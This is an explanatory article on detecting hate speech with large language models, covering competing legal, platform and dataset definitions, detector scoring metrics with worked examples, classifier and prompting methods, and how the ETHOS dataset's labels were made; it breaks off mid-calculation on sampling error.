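# Hate speech detection with large language models: agreement with human labels, prompt sensitivity and fairness

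## What counts as hate speech, and how is a detector scored?

Hate speech detection is the task of deciding whether a text attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic, meaning a trait that a definition of hate speech lists, such as race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation. Human reviewers, keyword lists and purpose-built classifiers have all done this work. It is increasingly done by large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, including an instruction to label a comment. The task is hard partly because careful readers can disagree. Suppose someone writes under a local news story, "Lovely neighbours, but nobody from that country has ever been on time for anything." One reader takes this as a fond grumble and labels it harmless. Another labels it hate speech because it attributes a fault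 to everyone of one nationality. They disagree about how bad a generalisation has to be to count as hate speech and whether the writer's good humour matters, and the comment itself doesn't settle either question.

The main reason to automate this judgement is the volume of content. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, point to the scale and speed at which platforms spread content, and add that LLMs now make it easier to produce hateful material and adapt it until it evades existing detectors. The work also strains human reviewers, who spend the day reading the worst of what others have posted. Annotators, who label texts for research datasets, read the same material. Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025), in *HATEPRISM*, reviewed 38 papers that introduce hate speech datasets and checked, among other things, whether each paper covered therapy for the annotators. Even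 with automation, somebody still has to decide what counts as hate speech.

### Definitions in law, on platforms and in datasets

EU criminal law defines hate speech narrowly. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008), which is still in force, requires member states to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group. The list does not include sex, disability or sexual orientation. States may limit the offence to conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order. The European Commission's *Extending EU crimes to hate speech and hate crime* describes an attempt, begun in 2021, to let the Union set wider minimum rules, but this needs the Council's agreement and the European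 Parliament's consent.

The United Nations' working definition is far broader and carries no criminal penalties. It covers any communication that attacks people, or speaks of them in pejorative or discriminatory terms, on the basis of who they are. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this definition to choose datasets for a survey in *From Languages to Geographies*.

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is much longer than either and sorts attacks into two tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious attacks, including comparing people to vermin, calling them terrorists, hoping they die and describing them with slurs. Tier 2 covers insults about character or intellect, calls for exclusion and some kinds of cursing. The policy has many exceptions, some of them narrow. For example, users may curse at a gender after a romantic break-up, and may allege mental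 illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation.

Researchers usually want a short definition of hate speech. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of 3,728 brief written test cases for detectors, defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for being part of it.

| Definition | Who is protected | Is an insult enough? | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
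| Council of the European Union | Groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | No, the speech must incite violence or hatred | Yes, the conduct must be intentional |
| UN working definition | Open list: religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender "or other identity factor" | Yes, pejorative language is enough | No mention of it |
| Meta | Ten listed characteristics, age in combination with one of them; migrants and refugees against Tier 1 attacks only | Yes, if serious and outside the exceptions | Chiefly for exceptions: quoted or reclaimed slurs are allowed if the intention is clear |
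| Röttger and colleagues | Age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation | Yes, if it amounts to abuse | No separate test, but condemning hate or reclaiming a slur is not hateful |

These differences change the labels of ordinary sentences. "I hate immigrants" is one of the plainest hateful examples that Röttger and colleagues give, and it would very probably count under the UN's wording too. Meta protects immigrants only against Tier 1 attacks, which don't include bare statements of hatred, so on a plain reading the sentence may stay up. In the EU, a prosecutor would have to show incitement and argue that "immigrants" stands for a national or ethnic origin. The comment about unpunctual neighbours is harder to classify. It is not a crime under the EU framework decision, but it might be pejorative enough for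 the UN. Meta's examples of insults about character include cowardice and dishonesty, and lateness seems milder than both. Under HateCheck's definition, the label depends on whether one considers the comment "abuse".

Platforms also change their rules, so a label that is correct under a platform's policy needs to include the policy's date. An earlier version of Meta's policy listed "I hate" and "I despise" among the expressions of contempt that users could not aim at a protected group, but the current list omits them. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg counts 29 versions of the written hate speech rules on nine platforms since 2022, although one of the nine, Truth Social, has no hate rule.

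Researchers don't agree on a definition either. Paschalides and colleagues compare the definitions behind four English datasets. The definition for Dynamic, a collection of texts that annotators wrote to fool classifiers, excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. The definition for MHS, a set of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, covers hostility over any actual or perceived innate characteristic, so the same insult to men can count as hate speech in MHS but not in Dynamic. For a third dataset, HateXplain, Paschalides and colleagues could not confirm the exact definition and used one from an older paper.

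Papers often don't state which definition of hate speech they use, though estimates of how often vary. According to *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a paper on moderation with LLMs, very few computer science papers state the definition they adopt. Rizwan and colleagues found a clear definition in 66% of the 38 dataset papers they reviewed. That share may be higher than in the field as a whole, because they favoured influential papers and because a paper that introduces a dataset has more reason than most to define its labels. Only 16% of the papers had checked their definition against national law, and three referred to the rules of the platform that the texts came from.

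Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, found 14 recurring elements in 20 existing definitions. Four appear in almost every definition: a form of communication, a target, some problematic content, and the attributes for which the speaker attacks the target. The other ten add detail, such as a list of the attributes, the possible consequences, exceptions, or a note that hate can be implicit. Melis and colleagues advise against making "protected groups" the defining factor, because the list of such groups varies with culture and law, and a definition that relies on it depends on another definition. They prefer to refer to inherent characteristics that the speaker attributes to a group. Their argument is sound on circularity, but a list is easier to apply, because annotators can look up whether pregnancy or caste counts instead of having to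 decide alone whether it is an inherent characteristic.

Even a fixed text leaves room for dispute, partly because the meaning of words varies from place to place. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of a short form of "Pakistani" that is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom. Informed reviewers can also read the same post differently. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video of a local politician in the UK. Its ruling, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, found that the video contained hate speech against refugees.

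### Hate speech, offensive language and abuse of one person

To define offensive language, Melis and colleagues drop the fourth element of their basic definition of hate speech, the attributes for which the speaker attacks someone. All hate speech is therefore offensive, but plenty of offensive speech, such as swearing at a parking ticket, isn't hateful. Abuse of a single person is harder to classify, because it can be vicious and still have nothing to do with who the person is. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, separates hate speech from personal attacks, which need not have any link to the target's identity, and from cyberbullying, which is repeated abuse of a victim who cannot defend themselves.

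HateCheck illustrates the distinction with near-identical sentences. "You make me sick" is not hate speech, but it becomes hate speech if the name of a protected group is added after "You". Röttger and colleagues also label "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful, since capitalists are not a protected group. These labels make sense if hate speech is defined by the grounds of the attack rather than its severity. A text that is not hate speech can still break another rule. Meta, for example, handles specific threats under a separate policy on violence and incitement.

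In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) tried to separate hate speech from merely offensive language. They collected about 25,000 tweets containing at least one word from a lexicon that internet users had identified as hate speech, and had three or more crowd workers label each tweet as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. The instructions warned that no single word, however offensive, made a tweet hateful. The majority label was hate speech for only 5% of the tweets and offensive language for 76%. The words alone were a very poor guide to hate speech because people also used them in song lyrics, jokes between friends and everyday talk.

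However, the workers did not apply the distinction evenly. They tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hateful and sexist ones as only offensive, although the definition they had received did not distinguish between groups. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), a study of LLMs that includes a survey of people, made a similar distinction in the examples it gave participants. It illustrated hate speech with a call to deport a whole religious group as terrorists, and offensive language with a remark built around a common sexist insult. One could defend that choice, since the remark is aimed at one person's behaviour. But sex is on nearly every list of protected characteristics, and if annotators label sexist abuse as "offensive", a detector that reproduces their labels will do so too.

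### Scoring a detector against human labels

Researchers score a detector by comparing its output with human labels, which in datasets such as ETHOS come from several annotators per comment. They treat the labels as correct, so every score below measures agreement with the particular people who labeled the data. Paschalides and colleagues point out that matching a dataset's labels does not show that a model followed the dataset's definition.

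Suppose that a person and a model each label the same 100 comments.

| | Model: hate | Model: not hate |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: hate** | 36 true positives (TP) | 8 false negatives (FN) |
| **Human: not hate** | 12 false positives (FP) | 44 true negatives (TN) |

A false negative is hate speech that the model misses, which leaves its targets exposed to it. A false positive is harmless or rude speech that the model flags as hate speech, which can lead a platform to remove a comment that broke no rule. The person and the model agree on 36 + 44 = 80 of the 100 comments, so the accuracy is 80%.

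Accuracy combines the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, here 36 of 48, and recall is the share of the hate speech that the model finds, here 36 of 44. A model can raise precision at the expense of recall by flagging only blatant slurs, or raise recall at the expense of precision by flagging nearly everything. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is low when either is low. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, an ordinary average would be 0.55, while F1 is 0.18. Many papers report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 for the hate class and the F1 for the other class. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful comments that the model flags and the share of harmless comments that it leaves unflagged, so each class has equal weight whatever its size.

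Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. The person labeled 44% of the comments hate speech and the model 48%. If both had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "hate" 0.44 × 0.48 = 0.21 of the time and on "not hate" 0.56 × 0.52 = 0.29 of the time, for a total of 0.50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With an observed agreement of 0.80, that is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.60. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

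In a second example, hate speech is rare among the 100 comments. The human and the model both label 2 comments as hate and 78 as not hate, so they still agree on 80. The human alone labels 3 as hate, and the model alone labels 17 as hate.

| Measure | Formula | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.82 | 0.40 |
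| F1 (hate class) | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Macro-F1 | (F1 for hate + F1 for not hate) / 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)) / 2 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Kappa is low because chance alone would produce nearly all of the agreement. The human labels 5% of the examples as hate and the model labels 19%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.19 + 0.95 × 0.81 = 0.779. The observed agreement is only 0.021 higher, out of a possible 0.221. A program that always answered "not hate" would reach 95% accuracy on this set, with a kappa of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

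Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that are hate speech. If hate speech fell from 44% of comments to 5% and the model from the first set kept the same recall and false alarm rate, its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.80, but its kappa would drop from 0.60 to about 0.21. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of hate speech is therefore risky, and researchers often choose that share when they collect the texts.

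Davidson and colleagues also found a base rate of 5% in their tweets, and their labels show how high overall agreement can hide disagreement where it matters most, on the hateful tweets. The crowdsourcing company reported 92% agreement between workers. Yet a majority of workers labeled 5% of the tweets as hate speech, while every worker who saw the tweet did so for only 1.3%. At least one worker therefore disagreed on roughly three in four of the tweets labeled hateful.

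For more than two raters the usual statistic is Fleiss' kappa. It has the same form, but the observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label, averaged over all texts, and the chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each label. Röttger and colleagues had five annotators check every case in HateCheck and report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. With about 68% of the cases hateful, this means pairs of annotators agreed about 97% of the time. Agreement was this high partly because they left out humour, since the campaigners and researchers they consulted had no consensus on when a joke is hateful. After the check they also dropped 173 of the 3,901 cases. On 22 of these, fewer than four of the five annotators had agreed with the intended label, and the rest came from the same templates as those 22.

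## How does a language model classify a comment?

Every automatic method needs a source for its definition of hate speech. The source can be texts that people have labelled, the general training of a language model, or a written rule. It determines what a platform or researcher has to change when the definition changes.

### Keyword lists and word counts

The earliest automatic filters compared each comment with a list of banned words, so whoever compiled the list decided what counted as hate speech. Such a filter lets through the comment about the unpunctual neighbours because it contains no suspicious word. A filter with "dyke" on its list would flag the harmless sentence "They are building a new dyke near the beach". *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland, 2024) quotes that sentence from HateCheck, which uses it to test whether a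 detector reacts to the word alone.

Word-count classifiers replaced the hand-made list with weights learned from labelled comments. The program counts the words in a comment, multiplies each count by the weight for that word and adds up the results. A word that occurs mostly in comments labelled as hate gets a high weight, so the training labels determine what the classifier flags. Because the program ignores word order, "Immigrants are people, not vermin" and "Immigrants are vermin, not people" get the same score, unless it also counts short runs of words. Even so, a word-count classifier that Paschalides and colleagues trained on HateXplain's own labels separated hateful, offensive and normal posts slightly better than GPT-6 Sol, a commercial LLM that had not been trained on those labels.

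### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier starts from a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The model splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates every vector using the other tokens, so that the vector for "vermin" depends on whether "not" stands before it. The classifier then needs one vector for the whole comment. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) used the vector of a special marker for older BERT-type models and the vector of the last token for LLMs. An LLM processes text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire comment.

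In the simplest version, a final layer turns this vector *h* into a single score, *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the comment if that number exceeds a threshold.

During training, the program compares this number with the human label for each comment and shifts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Girón and colleagues went through their training data up to five times. For the larger LLMs, they kept the original parameters fixed and trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, still took about 35 hours to train on a dataset of 39,568 comments.

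A fine-tuned classifier has to infer a definition of hate speech from the labels in its training data, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. When Meta removed "I hate" from its list of banned expressions, a team using such a classifier would have had to relabel the affected examples and train it again. The labels don't fully determine the classifier's decisions, either. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models of similar accuracy labeled the same content differently because of small choices in training, such as the random seed.

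### Prompting a general language model

An LLM can classify a comment without any training on hate speech labels. The user writes a prompt with an instruction and the comment, and the model produces an answer. For example, Kumarage and colleagues used a zero-shot prompt, asking whether the text was hateful and telling the model to reply only "Yes" or "No".

To produce the answer, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. One can let it generate a word and take that as the label, or read the scores of the candidate answers directly. Suppose the score is 2.0 for "hate" and 1.0 for "not hate", treating each answer as one token. The softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities:

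P(hate) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

The comment is labelled hate speech at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 0.73. To reach 0.8, the score for "hate" would have to be about 1.39 higher than the other score. A higher threshold reduces false positives but misses more hate speech, and the model doesn't determine which error is worse.

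The safety classifier Shieldstral reads only the scores for "yes" and "no" and normalises them into one continuous score, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). If an ordinary LLM is scored the same way but puts most of its probability on the first word of a refusal, a score of 0.73 is based only on the small probability left for "yes" and "no".

A score of 0.73 means a 73% chance that the comment is hateful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 73 of every 100 comments with this score carry the label "hate". Calibration can change from one version of a model to the next. Zentropi found that the second version of its classifier, CoPE, puts more probability on its chosen answer than the first did. In the model card, *CoPE-B-A4B*, the company tells users to reset their thresholds on a labelled sample of their own traffic.

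If one reads the generated word instead, the label depends on the temperature setting. The model divides the scores by the temperature, converts the results to probabilities, and picks a token at random according to them. In the example, a temperature of 1 yields "hate" 73% of the time, so two runs on the same comment would disagree about 39% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "hate" rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. Near zero, the model almost always picks the higher-scoring answer. This makes labels repeatable but hides how uncertain the model was, since probabilities of 51% and 99% both produce "hate".

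When a zero-shot prompt doesn't define hate speech, the model draws the boundary using its prior, meaning the associations it acquired from its training text and from later training to behave safely. Nobody wrote this boundary down, and it can differ between models. A few-shot prompt adds some labelled comments, which show the model where the user draws the line without changing its parameters. Kumarage and colleagues review early work in which GPT-3 did best with examples and no instruction. But GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

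### Forced answers, written reasoning and refusals

Models don't always keep to the requested format. When models in Kumarage and colleagues' 2023 experiments added explanations, the researchers searched the outputs by hand for words such as "hateful" or "not hateful". It is now common to restrict the output in advance. Paschalides and colleagues had commercial LLMs return a fixed format without explanations. They also tested structured decision models, which take a question and a list of permitted answers, score each answer and return one. These can be far cheaper. Classifying 1,000 HateCheck texts cost about $0.03 with Jev, a hosted decision model, and $1.18 with GPT-6 Sol.

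Alternatively, the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. It then predicts the answer from text that includes this reasoning, so it can first work through, say, whether a slur is a quotation. ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools, notes that such models generate hundreds of extra tokens per decision, which makes them slow and expensive on a busy platform. The reasoning probably also makes the scores less informative. Once the model has written that a comment is plainly hateful, "yes" is almost certain to follow, so the probability of "yes" is no longer a good measure of how close the case was.

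Sometimes a model refuses to answer because the comment triggers its safety training. Kumarage and colleagues counted these refusals as "hate" because the refusal messages mentioned hateful or offensive language. That is reasonable for open abuse, but a comment that quotes a slur to condemn it may also provoke a refusal, so the rule probably adds false positives. Girón and colleagues keep the unanswered comments, because discarding them would bias the results. They append the opening of the answer format to whatever the model wrote and check whether "Yes" or "No" is the more probable continuation. Every comment then gets a label, although some labels are continuations of a refusal.

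### Moderation endpoints

A moderation endpoint is a ready-made service that scores content in a fixed set of categories. OpenAI's is free and returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Its "hate" category covers content that expresses or encourages hatred of people for their race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. A separate category covers hate that includes violence or serious harm. Hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Age is not on the list, so an attack on old people would presumably also count as harassment, although it is hate speech under HateCheck's definition.

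Users can choose their own thresholds but cannot edit these categories. OpenAI warns that those thresholds may need recalibration when it upgrades the underlying model. The hate categories also apply only to text, so an image sent without accompanying text gets a hate score of 0, even if it is a meme with a slur written across it.

OpenAI's current moderation model dates from September 2024. According to the company's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), its training data combine real-world content with identifying details removed, expert annotation and synthetic examples. OpenAI wrote the category definitions, but the model learned to apply them from labelled examples, much like other fine-tuned classifiers.

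Perspective API, the best-known older service, comes from Google's Jigsaw unit and scores comments for toxicity, which is broader than hate speech. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help to users moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) consider the consequences for research, which relied on Perspective as a standard measure of toxicity. After the closure, researchers will no longer be able to use it to score new texts.

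### Models that apply a written policy

Policy-reading models receive the policy together with the comment. The user can change the definition of hate speech by editing the policy, without changing the model. In late 2025, Chakrabarti and colleagues listed eleven moderation systems and found only three, apart from their own, that deliberately supported this. Several more are now available.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Answer |
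|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 20 or 120 billion | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (NVIDIA) | By January 2026 | 4 billion | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
| CoPE-B-A4B (Zentropi) | May 2026 | 25.2 billion, with 3.8 billion active at a time | One token, 1 or 0 |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | August 2026 | 3 billion | A score for "yes" to a question about the policy |

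NVIDIA describes its model as a guardrail that works with users' own safety policies. Zentropi, OpenAI and Mistral publish their models' weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a small forum can run the models on its own hardware.

A model won't necessarily apply the policy in its prompt. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, CoPE's makers argue that even the most advanced general models tend to classify in line with their own safety training. To counter this, they train on the same comment paired with several contradictory policies, so that the correct label depends on the policy. For example, the comment about the neighbours might violate a broad policy that bans microaggressions, but it doesn't violate a narrow one that bans only violent threats. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will get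 one of the two wrong. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderate policy for each type of harm and four stricter or looser versions of it. For some types, they then made small changes to each version, such as removing one protected group, which produced about 15 to 25 variants.

A tool built on GPT-4, rather than people, labelled most of this material. The team had an LLM rewrite each policy in different words, used the tool to label the same texts under both wordings, and reviewed only the texts on which the labels differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. This finds ambiguous wording efficiently, but it would not reveal a rule that GPT-4 misread in the same way under both wordings, so CoPE may have learned some of GPT-4's prior along with the rule. The team also avoided policies that require the reader to infer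 an author's intentions, but the EU framework decision and some of Meta's exceptions do require intent.

Zentropi's own tests partly support the claim about general models. On hate speech policies that were not in CoPE-B's training data, GPT-5.4 slightly outperformed CoPE-B (F1 of 0.91 against 0.87). On toxicity, which Zentropi defines narrowly as incivility towards other people in the conversation, GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but only 41% of its flags were right, against 76% for CoPE-B. This is what one would expect if a general model follows a policy well when the policy's definition of a term matches the ordinary meaning, but reverts to the ordinary meaning when it doesn't.

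CoPE makes mistakes when a rule is vague and leaves gaps for the model to fill. Karg used it to apply platforms' written policies to test statements and marked any verdict with a confidence below 65% as borderline. Snapchat's short rule bans content that demeans or defames people on the basis of, among other things, immigration status. Under several versions of that rule, CoPE removed a statement criticising immigration policy, which Karg had written as an example of permitted speech. Its confidence in such errors reached 79% on Snapchat's rules, so some of them were not marked as borderline.

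According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which also needs a lot of time and computing power. For its own products, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that a slower model should check.

### Checklists

In the checklist method of Girón and colleagues, the LLM answers ten narrow yes-or-no questions about a comment, rather than a single question about whether it is hate speech. They include whether the text targets anyone because of a protected characteristic, uses slurs or negative stereotypes, dehumanises a group, wishes harm on it, or calls for its exclusion. The ninth is whether the speaker is serious and endorses the message, as opposed to quoting, reporting or joking. Each question goes to the model in a separate call, so one answer cannot influence another. The call includes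 an explanation of the question's scope and a few worked examples, and the model writes a short justification before answering.

The result is a row of ten ones and zeros. A decision tree, a branching sequence of yes-or-no tests learned from a dataset's human labels, turns the row into a label. In one published example, the tree checks for a slur or stereotype (yes), endorsement (yes), a threat (no), dehumanisation (yes) and scapegoating (no), and gives the label "hate". The comment about the neighbours would probably get a "yes" for a negative stereotype and a "no" for threats, so the label could depend largely on whether the model takes the writer to be joking. The checklist shows which question the readers disagree on, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

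The boundary between hate speech and other comments here depends on the questions the researchers wrote, the LLM's prior, which shapes how it interprets them, and the training labels, which determine how the answers combine. The learned trees made little use of the question about protected characteristics, which Girón and colleagues explain by its overlap with the more specific questions. But the question about threats refers only to "some group", which need not be a protected one. "Death to all capitalists" could therefore get a "yes", and a tree that skips the question about protected characteristics could label it hate speech, although HateCheck treats such comments as non-hateful.

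Girón and colleagues found that checklists outperformed a plain yes-or-no question for most of the models and datasets they tried. The comparison favours the checklist, though, because only the checklist came with worked examples and a decision tree trained on human labels. The checklist method is also slow, taking up to 2.7 seconds per comment with the largest model.

To isolate the effect of splitting the question, Paschalides and colleagues gave models the same definition whether they asked one question or several. They combined the separate answers with fixed rules, for instance that a text is hateful only if it both targets a group and is abusive. Across three datasets, splitting significantly improved the results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. Part of the reason is that errors add up when a text must pass every question. If a model correctly answers "yes" to each of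 two questions for 90% of hateful comments, and its errors are independent, only 81% pass both. In the worst case, a small model called Decider found 17% of HateCheck's hateful texts, down from 76% when asked directly. The improvements came mostly from models that had flagged far too many texts when asked directly.

Asking the model about each criterion in a separate question leaves a record of which criterion decided the verdict, which can help a reviewer with a borderline comment. Paschalides and colleagues caution against treating that record as a verified reason for punishing a user, because without human labels for each question, nobody knows which answers were right.

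## How were the ETHOS labels made, and how well do models reproduce them?

ETHOS is a set of 998 English comments from YouTube and Reddit, each labelled by people as hate speech or not. Since 2020, researchers have used it to test models ranging from word-count classifiers to recent LLMs. Scores range from below 50% to above 98%, but much of that spread comes from which comments the researchers used, which measure they reported and what they told the model. How the labels were made also limits what any of the scores can mean.

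### Choosing the comments

In earlier collections, hateful comments were often rare and mostly attacked the same few groups. To avoid both faults in *ETHOS*, Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues (2021) aimed for a small set with similar numbers of hateful and harmless comments, and similar numbers of attacks on each protected characteristic. Following Wikipedia, they define hate speech as insulting public speech directed at people because of a protected characteristic.

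The ETHOS researchers started with 454 YouTube comments, 120 of them hateful, from Hatebusters, a site whose volunteers report illegal hate speech on YouTube. They trained a classifier on these comments and used it to score new ones from two sources. One was the Hatebusters database, which they searched daily for two months, changing the search whenever one kind of hate was scarce. The other was an archive of Reddit comments from October 2017 and earlier, from which they used four forums. Members of Incels blamed their celibacy on women, and TheRedPill was a men's rights forum with misogynistic material. The_Donald was for supporters of Donald Trump and had a reputation for racist and antisemitic posts. On RoastMe, people ask strangers to insult them.

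The classifier gave each new comment a probability of being hateful. The researchers mainly read comments with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, where the classifier was least certain, and looked at a few below 0.1 or above 0.9 to catch gross errors. They labelled what they read, kept the comments that preserved the balance they wanted, retrained the classifier and repeated this until they had about 1,000 comments. This technique, called active learning, saves effort because labelling comments that the classifier already handles well improves it little. At the end they discarded the 454 comments they had started with.

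### Five votes per comment

Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight then voted on whether each comment contained hate speech. Those who said yes also judged whether it incited violence, whether it targeted particular people or a whole class of people, and which of six characteristics it attacked: gender, race, national origin, disability, religion or sexual orientation. They could select more than one characteristic.

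The researchers used only workers from the platform's most accurate tier and wrote 40 test questions to check their reliability. A trial run on 100 comments exposed mistakes in the test questions. The researchers' answer key marked one comment, which called a religious group pigs, as inciting violence, although the accompanying explanation was that it spread hatred but not violence. They had put another comment in the wrong category. They corrected both mistakes after feedback from the workers. The full run produced 5,360 judgements, slightly more than five per comment. The researchers then checked the results a final time and found a few errors.

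The published labels are fractions of votes. If three of five workers had called the comment about the unpunctual neighbours hate speech, its hate score would be 3/5 = 0.6. The scores for the follow-up questions count only the workers who said yes. If two of those three had ticked national origin, that score would be 2/3 = 0.67, although only two of all five workers had ticked it. For their own experiments, Mollas and colleagues turned scores of 0.5 or more into a yes and lower scores into a no.

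| Label | Fleiss' kappa | Comments with a score of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.814 | 433 |
| Incites violence | 0.865 | about 140 |
| Targets particular people | 0.854 | about 140 |
| Gender | 0.904 | 86 |
| Race | 0.931 | 76 |
| National origin | 0.917 | 74 |
| Disability | 0.977 | 53 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.954 | 73 |
| Religion | 0.963 | 81 |

One file contains all 998 comments with their hate scores, and a second contains the hateful comments with the other eight labels. Papers disagree about the size of the second file. Mollas and colleagues give 433 comments in their text, as does *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025). *GAAPO* (2025), a paper on improving prompts, gives 443, which is also the total for the six characteristics in the table above. That total counts a comment twice if it attacks people for both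 race and gender, so the file most likely has 433 comments, and 443 is the number of labels.

With 43% of the comments hateful, a kappa of 0.814 means that pairs of workers agreed about 91% of the time. This is surprisingly high for comments that a classifier could not label confidently, though a comment can easily confuse a classifier based on word counts and still be clear to a person. Agreement was probably also higher because the researchers had hand-picked the comments before any worker saw them, and because the test questions favoured workers who judged hate speech as the researchers did.

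The kappas for the six characteristics are higher still, since it is easier to tell which group a comment attacks than whether the attack amounts to hate speech. But some of these values are hard to reconcile with the published votes. Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021), in *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, found 136 comments in the file with some race-based hate speech, but only 76 with a race score of at least 0.5. Presumably, at least one worker chose race for each of the other 60 comments, but most did not. Even if only one worker in five chose race for each of those 60, and the workers agreed perfectly on every other comment, kappa for race would be at most about 0.85, below the reported 0.931. Mollas and colleagues may have calculated it from a different set of votes.

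### What a score on ETHOS measures

The selection method makes ETHOS hard for word-count classifiers. Logistic regression, a standard classifier of this kind, reached 67% accuracy, compared with 57% for a program that always answers "not hate". LLMs have different weaknesses, so the same comments may not be difficult for them. Ordinary comment sections contain many more plainly harmless comments, so a detector's accuracy there could be much higher than on ETHOS.

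Precision would probably be much lower in a collection with a smaller share of hate speech than ETHOS. The best classifier that Mollas and colleagues tried, DistilBERT, found 76% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 17% of the rest, so 78% of its flags were right. In a collection with 5% hate speech, like the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, only about 19% of its flags would be right with the same error rates. The false alarm rate might well be lower on easier comments, but ETHOS can't be used to estimate how much lower.

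With a cut-off at 0.5, the labels don't show how close the vote was. A comment that three of five workers called hate speech gets the same label as one on which all five agreed, and a model's error counts the same whether two workers gave the same answer or none did. The reported kappa suggests that pairs of workers disagreed about 9% of the time. If all the disagreement came from three-to-two votes, about 15% of comments would have had such a vote. If it all came from four-to-one votes, the figure would be about 23%. In both cases, a worker's vote would match the majority on roughly 94 to 95% of comments. A model with a higher score would agree with the majority more often than the workers themselves did.

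The comments are also old. Those from Reddit date from 2017 or earlier, so a good score on them is no evidence that a model recognises code words that came into use later. The dataset had gaps even when it was new. Mollas and colleagues trained a neural network on ETHOS and tested it on tweets from another dataset. It failed to recognise a common phrase mocking Chinese speech as racial, and ETHOS has no example of that phrase. They also warn that a model trained on short comments may fail on longer documents.

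ETHOS also lacks context. People who post on RoastMe ask to be insulted, but the dataset contains only the replies. One comment reads, "I see the depression caused her to gain more weight." This may be a cruel remark about a stranger or an insult that its target had asked for, and neither the workers nor a model can tell which from the text.

### Sampling error

With fewer than a thousand comments, luck can move a score by several points. If a detector labels a share *p* of *n* comments correctly, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an accuracy of 80% on all 998 comments, that is

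1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 998) ≈ 0.025,

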